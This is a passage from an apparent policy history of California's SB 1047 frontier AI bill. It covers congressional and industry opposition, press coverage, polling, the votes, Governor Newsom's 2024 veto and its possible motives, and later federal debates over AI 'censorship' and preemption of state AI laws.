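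Lofgren also had better evidence for some of her views. She cited academic research on the risks of open models and accurately described the finding of the Commerce Department's July report on open weights. When Newsom vetoed the bill, she argued in House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto of Over-Restrictive California AI* (2024) that AI rules should be based on empirical data and were a matter for the federal government, but she did not mention open source or start-ups.

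Politico reported another possible motive for Pelosi's opposition, which was that her daughter might one day run against Wiener for Pelosi's seat in Congress. Pelosi told KQED in a radio interview that her opposition had "nothing to do with elections".

### Fei-Fei Li's op-ed and the people who cited it

In her statement, Pelosi relied on other critics and did not discuss any provision of SB 1047. She gave the most prominence to Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who led the creation of ImageNet, a collection of labelled pictures that helped start the modern AI boom. In a *Fortune* op-ed on 6 August, Li (2024) had warned that the bill would have significant unintended consequences for the whole country. She argued that its penalties and its restrictions on open-source development would hurt universities and small companies most, because they already had far less data and computing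 power than the technology giants. She also objected to the kill switch.

*Fortune*'s author note for the op-ed described Li as a computer scientist "widely credited with being the 'Godmother of AI'". It did not mention World Labs, the AI start-up she had founded earlier that year. The *Financial Times* had reported in July that World Labs was worth more than $1 billion and that one of its investors was Andreessen Horowitz, which was the bill's most active opponent.

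Li may well have held the same opinion without the investment. She had campaigned for years for public computing resources for universities, and many academics with no start-up shared her concern about access to models. But the omission matters because people who used the article presented her as an independent scholar whose judgement could settle a technical dispute.

The next day, the California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber) promoted the op-ed in *‘Godmother of AI’ Warns SB 1047 AI Bill Restricts Innovation*. On 9 August, CalChamber (2024) featured both Li and Lofgren in an article on opposition to the bill. A week later, Pelosi cited Lofgren's letter and the joint letter, then referred "interested parties" to Li, whom she described as California's top AI academic. Longterm Wiki's *Pelosi Statement in Opposition to California Senate Bill 1047* preserves the text. Pelosi did not mention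 Andreessen Horowitz's stake and may not have known of it.

In a letter to Wiener on 21 August, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote that the company was joining others, including members of California's congressional delegation, in opposing the bill. According to Longterm Wiki's *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047*, Wiener replied that OpenAI had not criticized a single provision and had instead argued for leaving the matter to Congress. Lofgren and Eshoo had made the same argument two days before Kwon's letter.

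Trade associations then cited the politicians. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047* cites Lofgren and Khanna in its notes. On 29 August, CCIA (2024), a trade group for several large internet companies, listed the eight House members and Pelosi, whom it wrongly called the House minority leader.

By the end of August, Newsom could read objections from a famous scientist, nine members of Congress, OpenAI and several business groups. Much of this opposition was less independent than it looked. Li's op-ed and Lofgren's letter contained most of the reasoning about the bill itself, and both got the shutdown duty wrong. Politicians commonly rely on expert colleagues, and there is nothing improper about that, but the later endorsements add little evidence about what the bill would have done. After the veto, Newsom made Li one of the leaders of a working group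 on frontier models, according to a press release from Senator Scott Wiener's office.

### How journalists reported the claims

Reporters mostly presented the campaign's claims as one side of a political dispute. The *Chronicle* reported that Tan and others expected large companies to stop publishing open models, then gave the $100 million threshold and Wiener's statement that the bill would cover only models more powerful than any that existed at the time. It didn't state that the direct burden on start-ups was small, though a careful reader could infer this.

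The *Chronicle* also made a mistake about the prison claim. It reported that under the amendments, developers could no longer face perjury charges if a model they had certified as reasonably safe were to "run amok". But an honest certificate would not have been perjury before the amendments either. The story treated the opponents' reading of the clause as the law and the amendment as the fix. Reporting like this can keep a false claim in circulation after the provision it describes is gone.

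Headlines could also make a prediction sound more certain. Lofgren had written of "a real risk" that companies would incorporate elsewhere or withhold models from California. Opportunity Now, a San Jose opinion site, reprinted her words under a headline stating that the bill's regulations "will turn off innovation, cause companies to drop out of California".

The clearest corrections appeared in commentary. Lovely accused Andreessen Horowitz of lying, and Wiener and Encode Justice published rebuttals, but all of them openly favoured the bill. The Brookings Institution, a Washington research organization that took no part in the dispute, published *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* in September 2024. It counted the claim that start-up founders could go to jail among the misrepresentations. By then both houses had voted, and legislators had removed the perjury clause.

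### What the polls found

Polls on SB 1047 gave opposite results depending on who paid for them and how they described the bill. The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, which favours regulation, asked Californians about it three times. Its question described a law that would require companies to test advanced AI for safety and make them liable for catastrophic harm caused by their models if they had not taken appropriate precautions. Support was 59 percent in early July (20 percent opposed), 65 percent in early August (25 percent opposed) and 70 percent in late August (13 percent opposed).

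Gandhi told the House members that 77 percent of likely California voters supported the bill. That figure came from a David Binder Research poll for the Center for AI Safety, whose lobbying arm was another of the bill's sponsors. The question concerned a proposal to make companies test AI models for safety risks, the most popular part of SB 1047, and did not cover liability or open weights. YouGov found 78 percent support among registered voters in a poll for the Economic Security Project, whose California affiliate also sponsored the bill.

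A California Chamber of Commerce poll found 28 percent in favour of SB 1047 and 46 percent against. In the question, the Chamber told respondents that a new state agency would determine how companies could develop AI models, that small start-ups might pay tens of millions of dollars in fines for not carrying out bureaucrats' orders, and that companies might leave the state. Respondents were judging the campaign's description of the bill, including fines that very few start-ups could have faced.

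The Chamber's result suggests that this description persuaded people when it was all they heard. There is no sign that it reached the wider public. In the institute's polls, which described the bill the same way each time, support rose during the campaign's two most active months, although each poll had a margin of error of about four or five points. Most respondents had probably heard little about SB 1047 before a pollster described it, so none of these figures shows settled public opinion.

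### The final votes

The Assembly passed SB 1047 by 48 votes to 16 on 28 August, according to the official roll call in the California State Assembly's *Assembly Daily Journal* (2024), which lists every member by name. That evening, LAist's *California’s big AI regulation bill will likely head to Gov. Gavin Newsom's desk* reported the result as 41 to 9. This was probably an early count, since 41 is the minimum a bill needs to pass in the 80-seat chamber and members may add their votes later in the day.

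Democrats voted 46 to 7 for the bill, and another seven who were present that day did not vote on it. Republicans voted 9 to 2 against it, and six did not vote. A bill needs 41 votes however many members take part, so not voting has the same effect as voting no. Roughly a quarter of the Democrats present therefore withheld their support, which is a lot for a bill by a Democratic senator. On a contested elections bill earlier that day, all 17 votes against came from Republicans.

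Some of these Democrats may have listened to the campaign or to their colleagues in Congress. Two of the seven who voted no, Evan Low and Luz Rivas, were running to succeed Eshoo and Tony Cárdenas, who had both signed the joint letter and were giving up their House seats. That is suggestive at most, and other appeals failed. Lofgren and Eshoo addressed their letter of 19 August to Robert Rivas, the Assembly Speaker, who voted for the bill nine days later.

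Senate votes against the bill rose from one in May to nine in August, but votes in favour fell only from 32 to 30. Seven senators did not vote in May and only one did not vote in August, so much of the new opposition probably came from senators who had never supported the bill.

The Assembly was willing to regulate AI in other ways. On the same afternoon, it voted 73 to 0 for a bill requiring AI companies to provide tools for detecting AI-generated content, one of the nine bills Wiener had listed for Lofgren. SB 1047 was much more divisive, partly because of the campaign and partly because it required more of developers.

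Opponents failed to stop SB 1047 in either house, even after ten weeks of letters, lobbying and publicity. They had more success changing the text, where they helped to remove the perjury clause and secure the $10 million minimum, and the most success with Democrats in Washington. The bill had passed the Senate almost unopposed in May, but it reached Newsom with written objections from some of the best-known members of his party. The Assembly passed it with six fewer votes than it would have needed to override a veto.

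## Governor Newsom's veto of SB 1047

Newsom had until 30 September 2024 to sign or veto SB 1047, or it would become law without his signature. On 17 September he said on stage that he was worried about the bill's effect on open source. He vetoed it on 29 September, and his written veto message does not mention open source.

### The remarks at Dreamforce

Newsom made the September remarks at Dreamforce, the software company Salesforce's conference in San Francisco, while talking to its chief executive, Marc Benioff. Benioff is godfather to Newsom's oldest child, according to the Los Angeles Times. Newsom said the state wanted regulation that supported "risk-taking, but not recklessness". He said this was hard with SB 1047 because of its possible "outsized impact" and "the chilling effect, particularly in the open source community". Lazzaro (2024), in *California Governor's desk overflows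 with AI bills*, quoted the remark from TechCrunch.

The *Open Letter* asking Newsom for a veto, last updated the day before his remark, had made the same two points in a single sentence, saying that the bill would stifle open-source development and have a "downstream chilling effect". The letter applied that phrase to investment and small business, while Newsom applied it to open-source developers, which is slightly closer to its legal meaning. But he said nothing about speech, and "chilling effect" is a stock phrase in politics. His remark is good evidence that the open-source argument had reached him, but not of who brought it to him.

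Most of Newsom's comments on the bill that day concerned competition. "We dominate this space, and I don't want to lose that," he told the audience, according to Bloomberg's *Newsom Says He’s Concerned About ‘Chilling Effect’ of AI Bill* (2024). He said that signing the wrong bills over a few years could badly hurt the state's competitiveness, and that he was weighing which risks were demonstrable and which were hypothetical. He called some of the other AI bills on his desk "more surgical". Government Technology's *California Governor Signs AI Bill Around Election Misinformation* reported that he signed several bills against election deepfakes during the conversation and admitted that doing so was a bit of a "stunt".

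Newsom presented himself as undecided. He told the Los Angeles Times that he had watched two leaders in AI argue about the bill backstage and had asked himself whether to sign it. He said that with a bill like this, "it depends on who the last person on the call was". Others thought he had made up his mind. Mowshowitz noted that the bill's chances on the prediction market Polymarket fell from 46 to 20 percent that day, and Dean Ball said afterwards that the remark about a chilling effect had made the veto obvious.

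### The requests for a veto

The fullest request for a veto came from the California Chamber of Commerce (2024), which wrote to Newsom on 6 September for itself and 13 other organisations, including TechNet and the venture capitalists' association NVCA. The letter quoted his warning at a symposium in May that California could put itself in "a perilous position" if it over-regulated or chased "a shiny object". Newsom said this before Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator began their public campaigns, so he was already inclined to worry about over-regulation.

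The Chamber's letter argued that holding developers liable for other people's modifications would prevent them from open-sourcing large models. It asked Newsom to imagine a law that made engine designers guarantee that nobody would ever build a dangerous car around their engine, and held them "automatically liable" if someone did. By September this analogy described SB 1047 poorly, because a developer who had taken reasonable care would not have been liable for what a stranger built. The letter also covered start-ups, shutdown duties, vague definitions, national consistency and the tax revenue California might lose if investment moved elsewhere.

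Another group of organisations told Newsom that SB 1047 would bring California closer to European technology policy, which they blamed for Europe's weak technology sector. They wrote in R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* that an EU official had called the bill essential to aligning California's AI policy with Europe's. Chamber of Progress released an AI-generated rock song with the line "veto the chains that hold us down", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*. On the other side, more than 125 people in the entertainment industry, some of them prominent Democrats, signed a letter asking Newsom to approve the bill.

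### The reasons in the veto message

In his message to the state Senate, Newsom (2024) first objected that SB 1047 covered only the largest and most expensive models. He wrote that this could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous or more so.

Supporters of the bill did not believe this. Astral Codex Ten doubted that anyone held the opinion, since opponents had spent months demanding that small developers be left alone. But the Chamber of Commerce had made a similar argument to Newsom three weeks earlier. It wrote that the bill equated size with risk, which made it "simultaneously overly broad and too narrow", and that dangerous models that cost less to build could go "unchecked".

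The Chamber, however, used the bill's omission of cheaper models as a reason to have no law of this kind, rather than to ask for a broader one. Taken at face value, Newsom's objection is an argument for wider regulation that would cover smaller models, whose developers include the start-ups that the Little Tech campaign claimed to defend. Nancy Pelosi nevertheless thanked him for enabling "small entrepreneurs and academia — not big tech" to dominate, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024).

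Mowshowitz thought Newsom had contradicted himself by worrying about a chilling effect on small developers and then complaining that the bill exempted them. The two positions are compatible if size is a bad test of danger. A threshold based on computing power could discourage Meta from publishing a harmless large model and also miss a small model built to design pathogens. Biden's order had used a much lower threshold for biological models for a similar reason. But a law that misses some dangerous models can be extended to them later, and Newsom gave no evidence that a partial law would make the public complacent.

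He next objected that the bill did not consider whether a system was "deployed in high-risk environments", made critical decisions or used sensitive data. Instead, he wrote, it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. This objection was the closest in the message to what the campaign wanted. Andreessen Horowitz had asked for laws on the use of AI, not its development, and the California Chamber of Commerce had warned Newsom that a law aimed at how companies build AI, rather than how people use it, would look hostile to innovation.

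The objection fits SB 1047 poorly because the bill's duties applied to the model as a whole, so a developer would not have had to meet a separate standard for each basic function. Newsom's test also works poorly for the harms the bill covered. A model that drafts advertising copy for one customer may help another build a biological weapon, and the second customer will not report that use as high-risk. Sorting AI systems by use is more helpful where the danger comes from the setting, as with software that screens job applicants or helps run a hospital.

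That approach is also a large part of the European Union's AI Act, which puts its heaviest duties on listed high-risk uses. The groups that wrote to Newsom about Europe had asked for a veto to keep California away from such policies. Newsom vetoed the bill but recommended a European principle. Ball, who had opposed SB 1047, was alarmed by the prospect of California adopting this approach. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, he pointed out that anyone seeking a state contract in California already had to document all their uses of generative AI.

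Newsom also wanted regulation to adapt to the technology and to rest on "an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". The Open Letter had asked for rules grounded in evidence, and the Chamber had called SB 1047 an attempt to regulate "a technology that does not yet exist". The bill was more adaptable than Newsom suggested, since developers would have written their own safety protocols and, from 2027, a state agency could have changed the compute threshold. Newsom agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, whereas many opponents saw the lack of evidence as a reason to wait.

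Newsom disagreed with his allies OpenAI, Lofgren and the Chamber that the subject should be left to the federal government. He said a "California-only approach may well be warranted", especially if Congress did nothing. But the Chamber did get its fallback. It had offered to support an executive order or a bill the following year, perhaps building on federal safety guidance. Newsom cited the federal work on such guidance and promised to help find a path to legislation.

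In his veto message, Newsom's only direct statement about harm to the industry was that SB 1047 might curtail innovation. He did not mention start-ups, speech, censorship, prison, kill switches or companies leaving the state. The only phrase that sounds like a civil-liberties argument is "free-spirited cultivation of intellectual freedom", which he listed with California's universities and diverse workforce among the reasons the state leads in AI. In the next sentence he said he took seriously his responsibility to regulate the industry. He did not suggest that the bill threatened anyone's freedom of expression.

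### Fear of losing AI companies

Newsom's veto message was a public defence of his decision, so the reasons in it may not be the ones that mattered most. His remarks at Dreamforce support an economic explanation more than any other. He had said there that he did not want California to lose its dominance, and he began the veto message by noting that the state was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies.

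California's finances gave Newsom a practical reason to care about the technology industry's opposition. The state relies heavily on income tax from wealthy residents, so its budget rises and falls with the industry. Kim-Mai Cutler, an investor active in San Francisco politics, told Politico that Newsom was unlikely to sign a bill with so much organised local opposition, especially from the industry behind the biggest swings in that revenue. *Gavin Newsom and Silicon Valley quash AI safety effort* (White and Korte, 2024) also quoted his spokesman, Bob Salladay, who said the governor rejected a "friend-or-enemy framing" of the industry and had signed numerous AI bills that month.

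Newsom sometimes went against technology companies. In 2024 he signed a bill limiting addictive social media feeds for children over the objections of Chamber of Progress and NetChoice. But that law did not affect where companies trained AI models. In the same session he vetoed, for the second time, a bill requiring human operators in driverless trucks. The threat of companies leaving continued to influence politicians in Sacramento. *State Yields on AI Laws* (Wong, 2025) reported that technology companies had warned politicians that they would leave unless restrictive AI rules were dropped, and that activists thought the tactic had worked.

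The fear could have influenced Newsom whether or not it was justified. Mowshowitz argued that it was unjustified because the share prices of companies such as Nvidia barely moved on the day of the Dreamforce remarks or on the first trading day after the veto. This is some evidence that investors did not expect SB 1047 to slow the whole industry. It is weaker evidence about the bill's effect on open source, because the start-ups and academics who rely on free models do not have publicly traded shares.

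This explanation also overlaps with the open-source one. Newsom mentioned open-source developers while explaining how a bad law could damage an industry that California leads. He may have seen them mainly as part of that industry, and cared about the open-source argument because of jobs and tax revenue.

### Pelosi, donors and presidential ambition

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, noted that observers saw two key factors in the veto: lobbying by technology and venture-capital firms, and opposition from prominent California members of Congress. Pelosi was close to Newsom, and she praised the veto less than an hour after he announced it. Lofgren had written to him and personally urged state legislators to reject the bill. Their opposition made it politically easier for a Democratic governor to veto a bill that most Democratic legislators had supported.

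If Newsom was deferring to Lofgren and Pelosi, he did not adopt their reasons. Lofgren wanted the matter left to Washington, but Newsom defended the state's right to act. Pelosi wanted to protect small entrepreneurs, but Newsom objected that the bill left out small models. Private pressure is still possible, since it would not have to appear in the veto message, but the public record shows only that his colleagues wanted a veto and that he issued one.

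The argument that donors influenced the veto rests mainly on Ron Conway, an investor long active in San Francisco politics. The Los Angeles Times listed him among more than half a dozen technology executives and investors who each gave over $100,000 to Newsom's campaign against the 2021 recall. Astral Codex Ten, citing anonymous supporters of SB 1047, put Conway's gift at $200,000 and said he had helped organise the industry against the recall. Transformer reported that he lobbied hard against the bill. Andreessen Horowitz had a separate connection to Newsom through his friend Jason Kinney, whom it had hired as a lobbyist.

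These connections show access to Newsom, and his comment about the last person on the call suggests that access could matter, but they don't show that he vetoed the bill in exchange for anything. Conway made his donation three years before the bill existed, and he had also supported Wiener. According to Transformer, Conway owned stakes in both OpenAI, which opposed SB 1047, and Anthropic, which thought its benefits probably outweighed its costs, so it is unclear whether he stood to gain financially from a veto.

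A related explanation is that Newsom vetoed the bill to protect his chances of becoming president. Catie Stewart, a consultant who used to work for Wiener, told Politico that angering technology donors would be "a scary thing" for anyone planning to run for president within eight years. This concern was less urgent in September 2024, because Kamala Harris was the Democratic candidate and Newsom's own hopes were on hold. Voters also gave him little reason for a veto. Californians supported SB 1047 by 62 percent to 25 in a poll whose wording the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute had agreed on with Ball. A politician worried about donors could still have vetoed it, since few people would choose a president based on a bill they had barely heard of.

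### Advice from academics and doubts about the bill

On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that Fei-Fei Li would help lead the state's work on AI safeguards, together with Tino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley. All three supplied statements for the announcement, *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (California Governor's Office, 2024), so his staff must have been in touch with them before he published his decision. The announcement describes their task as an "empirical, science-based trajectory analysis" of frontier models, nearly the same unusual phrase that Newsom used in his veto message to explain what SB 1047 lacked.

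Li had interviewed Newsom on stage earlier that year and had then publicly opposed the bill. In *A Victory for Innovation and Open Source*, Andrew Ng (2024) gave her some of the credit for its defeat. He thanked Li and Stanford's AI institute, "who connected with politicians", as well as Martin Casado and Garry Tan for organising opposition. Ng was celebrating a win and did not mention any inside knowledge of the decision. In his veto message, Newsom stressed scientific evidence, as Li had, but he did not use her op-ed's main arguments, which concerned open source and the kill switch.

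The remaining possibility is that Newsom meant what he wrote, though several facts count against taking his veto message entirely at face value. Wiener told KQED's *California Blinks* that the governor's office had not engaged with his office while the bill was going through the legislature. If Newsom thought the bill should cover dangerous small models, he could have asked for an amendment. He did negotiate over other legislation. When he vetoed the driverless-truck bill that same weekend, he said he had offered several amendments that its backers had not accepted.

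Newsom's later conduct is also hard to reconcile with his veto message. SB 53, which he signed a year later, applies only to models above a compute threshold and considers where a system is deployed no more than SB 1047 did. It requires less of developers, so a crude threshold does less harm. This difference suggests that in 2024 he objected more to how much SB 1047 required of large developers than to its failure to cover small ones.

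Thad Kousser, a political scientist at UC San Diego, suggested to KQED that Newsom might simply have been cautious. Few people in Sacramento could predict how SB 1047 would affect the AI industry, and with so many industry voices calling it dangerous, a veto may have looked safer. That caution would reflect real doubt about the bill, but it would also mean the campaign could have influenced Newsom without convincing him that developers would go to jail or that open source would disappear. The number of worried people could have been enough, though many of them, as with the congressional letters, were relying on one another.

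Wiener's account of the veto softened with time. In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, released by his office on the day of the veto, he complained that Newsom had criticised the bill both for not going far enough and for going too far. In a July 2025 speech, published by Capitol Weekly in *Senator Scott Wiener* (2025), he said Newsom had made clear that the state needed to do something and "just didn't support what was before him". Wiener had good reason to be polite by then, because he was adding ideas from the governor's working group to SB 53. He described Li as one of the most vocal opponents of SB 1047, but he did not attribute the veto to her or to the open-source argument. Route Fifty's *California senator dings ‘ham handed’ approach to AI preemption* (2026) still explained the decision by quoting Newsom's line about a false sense of security.

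### How much the open-source argument mattered

Newsom repeated the open-source argument in public twelve days before the veto. Press reports do not record anyone prompting him to mention open-source developers, so he probably did not raise the concern only to please his audience. But the audience included many people from the technology industry, and he raised competitiveness in the same conversation.

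The argument's absence from the message is harder to interpret. Newsom or his staff may have decided that it no longer applied to the amended bill. They may have thought that a call for broader, evidence-based regulation would be easier to defend to a public that liked the bill. Or the argument may never have been important to him. The economic explanation has more support because it appears in both records, though only faintly in the second, and because it fits his remark in May and his other vetoes.

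Internal records could clarify how much the open-source argument influenced the veto. State departments write reports advising the governor on bills awaiting his signature. The reports on SB 1047 and drafts of the veto message would show whether open source was ever a main objection and, if so, who removed it. Calendars and correspondence would show how often Newsom or his staff heard from Conway, Kinney, Li and Pelosi in September, and what they asked for. An offer to sign the bill in return for an exemption for open-weight models would be strong evidence that the open-source argument decided the veto. A staff recommendation from before mid-June to veto any bill that made frontier developers liable would suggest that the campaign only reinforced a decision Newsom was already likely to make.

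## The charge of censorship in federal AI policy, 2023–2025

Opponents of SB 1047 seldom called it censorship. Marc Andreessen had already been using the word about AI for more than a year, but he was objecting to pressure on companies to control what their chatbots say. Republicans shared that objection, and it appeared in presidential orders starting in January 2025. Free-speech objections did not extend to the disclosure duties typical of frontier AI laws until an order in December 2025.

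### Andreessen's essay of June 2023

In *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen (2023) answered five fears about AI: that it will kill everyone, ruin society, take all the jobs, increase inequality and help bad people do bad things. He raised censorship only when he discussed the fear that AI will ruin society. He thought people with this fear were mostly worried about hate speech and misinformation, and wanted to control AI the way governments and activists had pressed social media companies to control posts.

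He accepted that any service that carries speech will restrict some content, such as child pornography and incitement to violence. But he called the slippery slope "an inevitability", arguing that once rules against even the worst content exist, agencies and pressure groups demand that companies suppress more and more. He thought the stakes were higher with AI because it was likely to become "the control layer for everything in the world".

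Fortune (2023) noted that Andreessen gave no specific example of AI censorship going too far. His evidence came from social media, where moderation has loosened as well as tightened. Elon Musk cut back moderation at Twitter after buying it in 2022, and Meta announced in January 2025 that it would end its American fact-checking programme.

Andreessen answered the fear of extinction by writing that AI is "math – code – computers" with no goals of its own, and that people who expected it to kill everyone had formed a cult whose claims nobody could test. He opposed new rules for AI companies on the grounds of regulatory capture. He compared sincere safety campaigners to the Baptists who supported Prohibition in the 1920s, and chief executives who asked for regulation to the bootleggers who profited from it. He also warned that stopping AI would take a world government that monitored every computer.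 That is an objection to surveillance and to a total ban, and neither Biden's order nor SB 1047 came close to such a ban.

Andreessen also knew that he was answering two groups, and remarked that the original AI safety people disliked the shift of attention to social harms. But he wrongly described "AI alignment" as the term used by people worried about social harms, which would make a laboratory's alignment work an effort to write a speech code. Researchers worried about catastrophe had used the term for years to mean getting an AI system to pursue the goals its designers intend.

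### Free speech in the 2024 campaign

At a rally in late 2023, Trump promised to repeal Biden's AI order and to ban the use of AI to censor Americans (Defense One, 2024). In their July 2024 platform, Republicans repeated the promise to repeal the order, accused Biden of imposing "Radical Leftwing ideas" on the technology, and called instead for "AI Development rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing" (Defense One, 2024).

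The platform did not specify which part of Biden's order threatened speech. The order's reporting rule for frontier models did not concern political opinions. The phrase about left-wing ideas more likely referred to Biden's push for agencies to guard against harm and discrimination in the use of AI, for instance in government benefits and health programmes. Adam Thierer, a technology analyst quoted in R Street Institute's *GOP platform distinguishes party from Democrats on tech matters*, thought the plank was a backlash against Biden's attempt to make AI policy alone.

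After the election, Andreessen retold the story of his disputed White House meeting in several interviews. On Joe Rogan's podcast in November, his account focused mainly on business. He said officials wanted only two or three government-controlled AI companies and had told him "don't even start startups", according to the Washington Examiner's *Why this tech billionaire left a White House meeting last spring*.

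Censorship was much more prominent in Andreessen's December interview with the journalist Bari Weiss. He told her that AI had been a "censorship machine" from the beginning, in remarks quoted by UnHerd. His example was Google's Gemini, which had produced pictures of a black George Washington, and he said such results were "100% intentional". He thought political control of AI was a thousand times more dangerous than political control of social media, "maybe a million times". He also told Weiss that the Washington meetings had left him "very scared" of the government's plans for the industry, according to TechCrunch's *Why Marc Andreessen was ‘very scared’ after meeting with the Biden administration* (2024). The introduction to the interview, The Free Press' *Marc Andreessen on AI, Tech, Censorship, and Dining with Trump*, attributes his support for Trump to his belief that the Biden administration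 held the technology industry in contempt and that the election was existential for AI, crypto and start-ups. It lists AI censorship as a separate topic and discloses that Andreessen and his wife were small early investors in the publication, which Weiss founded.

The two complaints can be combined into a reasonable argument. If two or three companies supplied all AI and the government controlled them, officials could influence the output of everyone's AI. Many competing models, including open ones, would make that much harder. But the argument requires evidence that officials wanted this control. The claim about two or three companies rests on the founders' account, which Sam Altman said he did not believe. Andreessen's own explanation of the Gemini images suggested that the companies, rather than the government, were responsible. He told Weiss that AI companies "were born woke" and that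 most of their employees agreed with the policies.

A month later, in the *New York Times* interview excerpted by Mind Matters, he described a view that the government "or adjuncts of the government" must control AI to prevent hate speech and misinformation, then immediately discussed his trip to Washington. The sequence made the alleged plan for the industry sound like a plan to control speech, though the replies he attributed to the official were about secrecy and the number of companies.

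### Three meanings of censorship

In these debates, "censorship" could refer to pressure on what models say, state laws that force companies to alter outputs or disclose information, or limits on training and releasing models. A frontier safety bill relates to each differently.

The Gemini episode is the standard example of pressure on what models say. In February 2024, users found that Gemini's image generator depicted the American founders and German soldiers of the Second World War as people of various races. Google paused the generation of images of people and explained that it had tuned the model to show a range of people but had failed to allow for requests where a range was plainly wrong. No law required this tuning. A private company's decision about its own product isn't censorship in the constitutional sense unless officials coerced the company, and Andreessen offered no evidence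 that they had.

SB 1047 had no rules on bias, hate speech or political opinion. It would still have put some pressure on developers to restrict outputs, since training a model to refuse requests for help with a biological weapon was one way to meet its standard. Such refusals restrict content narrowly, and they resemble the restrictions on incitement that Andreessen accepted in 2023. Someone who accepts his slippery-slope argument might worry that a later legislature would add misinformation to the list of harms, but that worry would be about the later law rather than SB 1047.

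State laws on outputs and disclosures raise more serious legal questions. In September 2024 the Ninth Circuit held that California had probably violated the First Amendment by making social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and misinformation. The judges thought the state was forcing companies to take positions on contested political subjects. But courts have long let governments require businesses to disclose plain facts about their products.

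Frontier transparency laws such as SB 53 fall between these cases. The date and nature of a safety incident are facts, but a company's assessment of catastrophic risk is partly an opinion about a disputed subject. A company could reasonably challenge a requirement to disclose that assessment as compelled speech. Calling the requirement censorship is misleading, however, because the company can still publish anything else it likes, including its view that the risk does not exist.

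Limits on training or release fit the ordinary idea of censorship best, at least where an official must approve a model before publication, as under the MONITOR Act. The legal argument depends on whether model weights are speech, which is unsettled. SB 1047 would have prohibited some releases, so a critic could have called that part of the bill censorship with some justification. But this meaning of censorship was the furthest from Andreessen's examples, hate-speech rules and Gemini.

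### Federal texts from January to July 2025

Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day in office. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, which required officials to review what agencies had done under Biden's order and, as Moore & Van Allen noted, to write an AI action plan. The new order's opening section said that American AI systems must be "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". The revocation ended the reporting duty for frontier models, but the complaint about ideology concerned the content of AI outputs.

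Vice President JD Vance discussed censorship and safety rules separately in his speech at the Paris AI summit on 11 February. He promised that American AI would not become "a tool for authoritarian censorship", and again used the black George Washington as his example. He used Andreessen's other argument against safety rules, warning that large established companies might ask for them to protect themselves. He also said that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. The United States then declined to sign the summit's joint declaration.

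Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick applied the word "censorship" to frontier AI safety work in June 2025, when he renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and said that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". The word was a stretch, because the institute had tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic under voluntary agreements and had no power to block a model or change its answers. Lutnick kept it testing models for national-security risks such as help with biological weapons.

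On 23 July 2025, Trump signed an order on "woke AI" together with the action plan. It required agencies to buy only language models that were "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral, and defined neutrality as not slanting answers towards "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). The order applied only to federal purchases, and Trump wrote that the government should hesitate to regulate models in the private market. In December, the White House budget office issued instructions for carrying out the order.

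A government may specify what it buys, so this order is easier to defend legally than a rule for every chatbot would be. But a company that sells one model to both agencies and the public has a reason to adjust that model for everyone. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court wrote that a state may not interfere with private speech to advance its own idea of ideological balance. The same principle would apply to federal officials who used contracts to pressure companies into changing the answers ordinary users receive. The administration itself used disclosure as a remedy, since the order let vendors show compliance by disclosing documents such as a model's system prompt (its standing instructions).

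### The failed moratorium on state AI laws

Meanwhile, the administration's allies in Congress tried to stop states from regulating AI. On 22 May 2025, the House passed a budget bill that would have barred states for ten years from enforcing most laws regulating AI models and systems. Senators then tied the moratorium to federal broadband money, and Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee and Ted Cruz of Texas briefly agreed to shorten it to five years. Blackburn abandoned the deal and moved to strike the moratorium. The Senate struck it on 1 July by 99 votes to 1, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voting against.

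The margin of the vote to remove the moratorium exaggerates the opposition to it, because even Cruz, its main sponsor in the Senate, voted for removal once the compromise had collapsed. Still, the moratorium would not have needed a compromise if it had had enough support.

Andreessen Horowitz says it supported the moratorium. The firm's *Who Regulates AI?* is a conversation between two of its policy executives and Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas School of Law. The main arguments are that a patchwork of state laws would burden start-ups and help China, and that the Constitution leaves the national market to Congress. On this view, states may regulate local uses of AI but not how companies build models. Frazier compared this division to letting California set speed limits but not redesign every car's engine. In its summary of the conversation, the firm makes no claim about censorship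 or free speech. OpenAI asked the White House in March 2025 for relief from state AI bills. It described its proposals as "freedom-focused", but mostly meant freedom to innovate.

Frazier put the number of state bills at about 1,100 but said the vast majority were narrow and dealt with local concerns. The patchwork was therefore much smaller than the total implied, at least for developers of frontier models. The constitutional argument is also weaker than the firm suggested. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld a California law on pork sold in the state, although most of the farmers who had to change their methods were outside California.

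The only prominent complaint about censorship in the Senate fight was directed at the industry. Blackburn said the moratorium could let large technology companies continue to exploit "kids, creators, and conservatives". To a Republican who thought Silicon Valley suppressed conservative opinion, a ban on state regulation protected the companies responsible.

### The December 2025 order

Republican leaders tried a second time for a moratorium in the autumn. A draft executive order against state AI laws leaked on 20 November and then apparently stalled while Congress again failed to act, according to DLA Piper's *New Executive Order aims to preempt state AI regulation* (2025). Trump signed the final version on 11 December.

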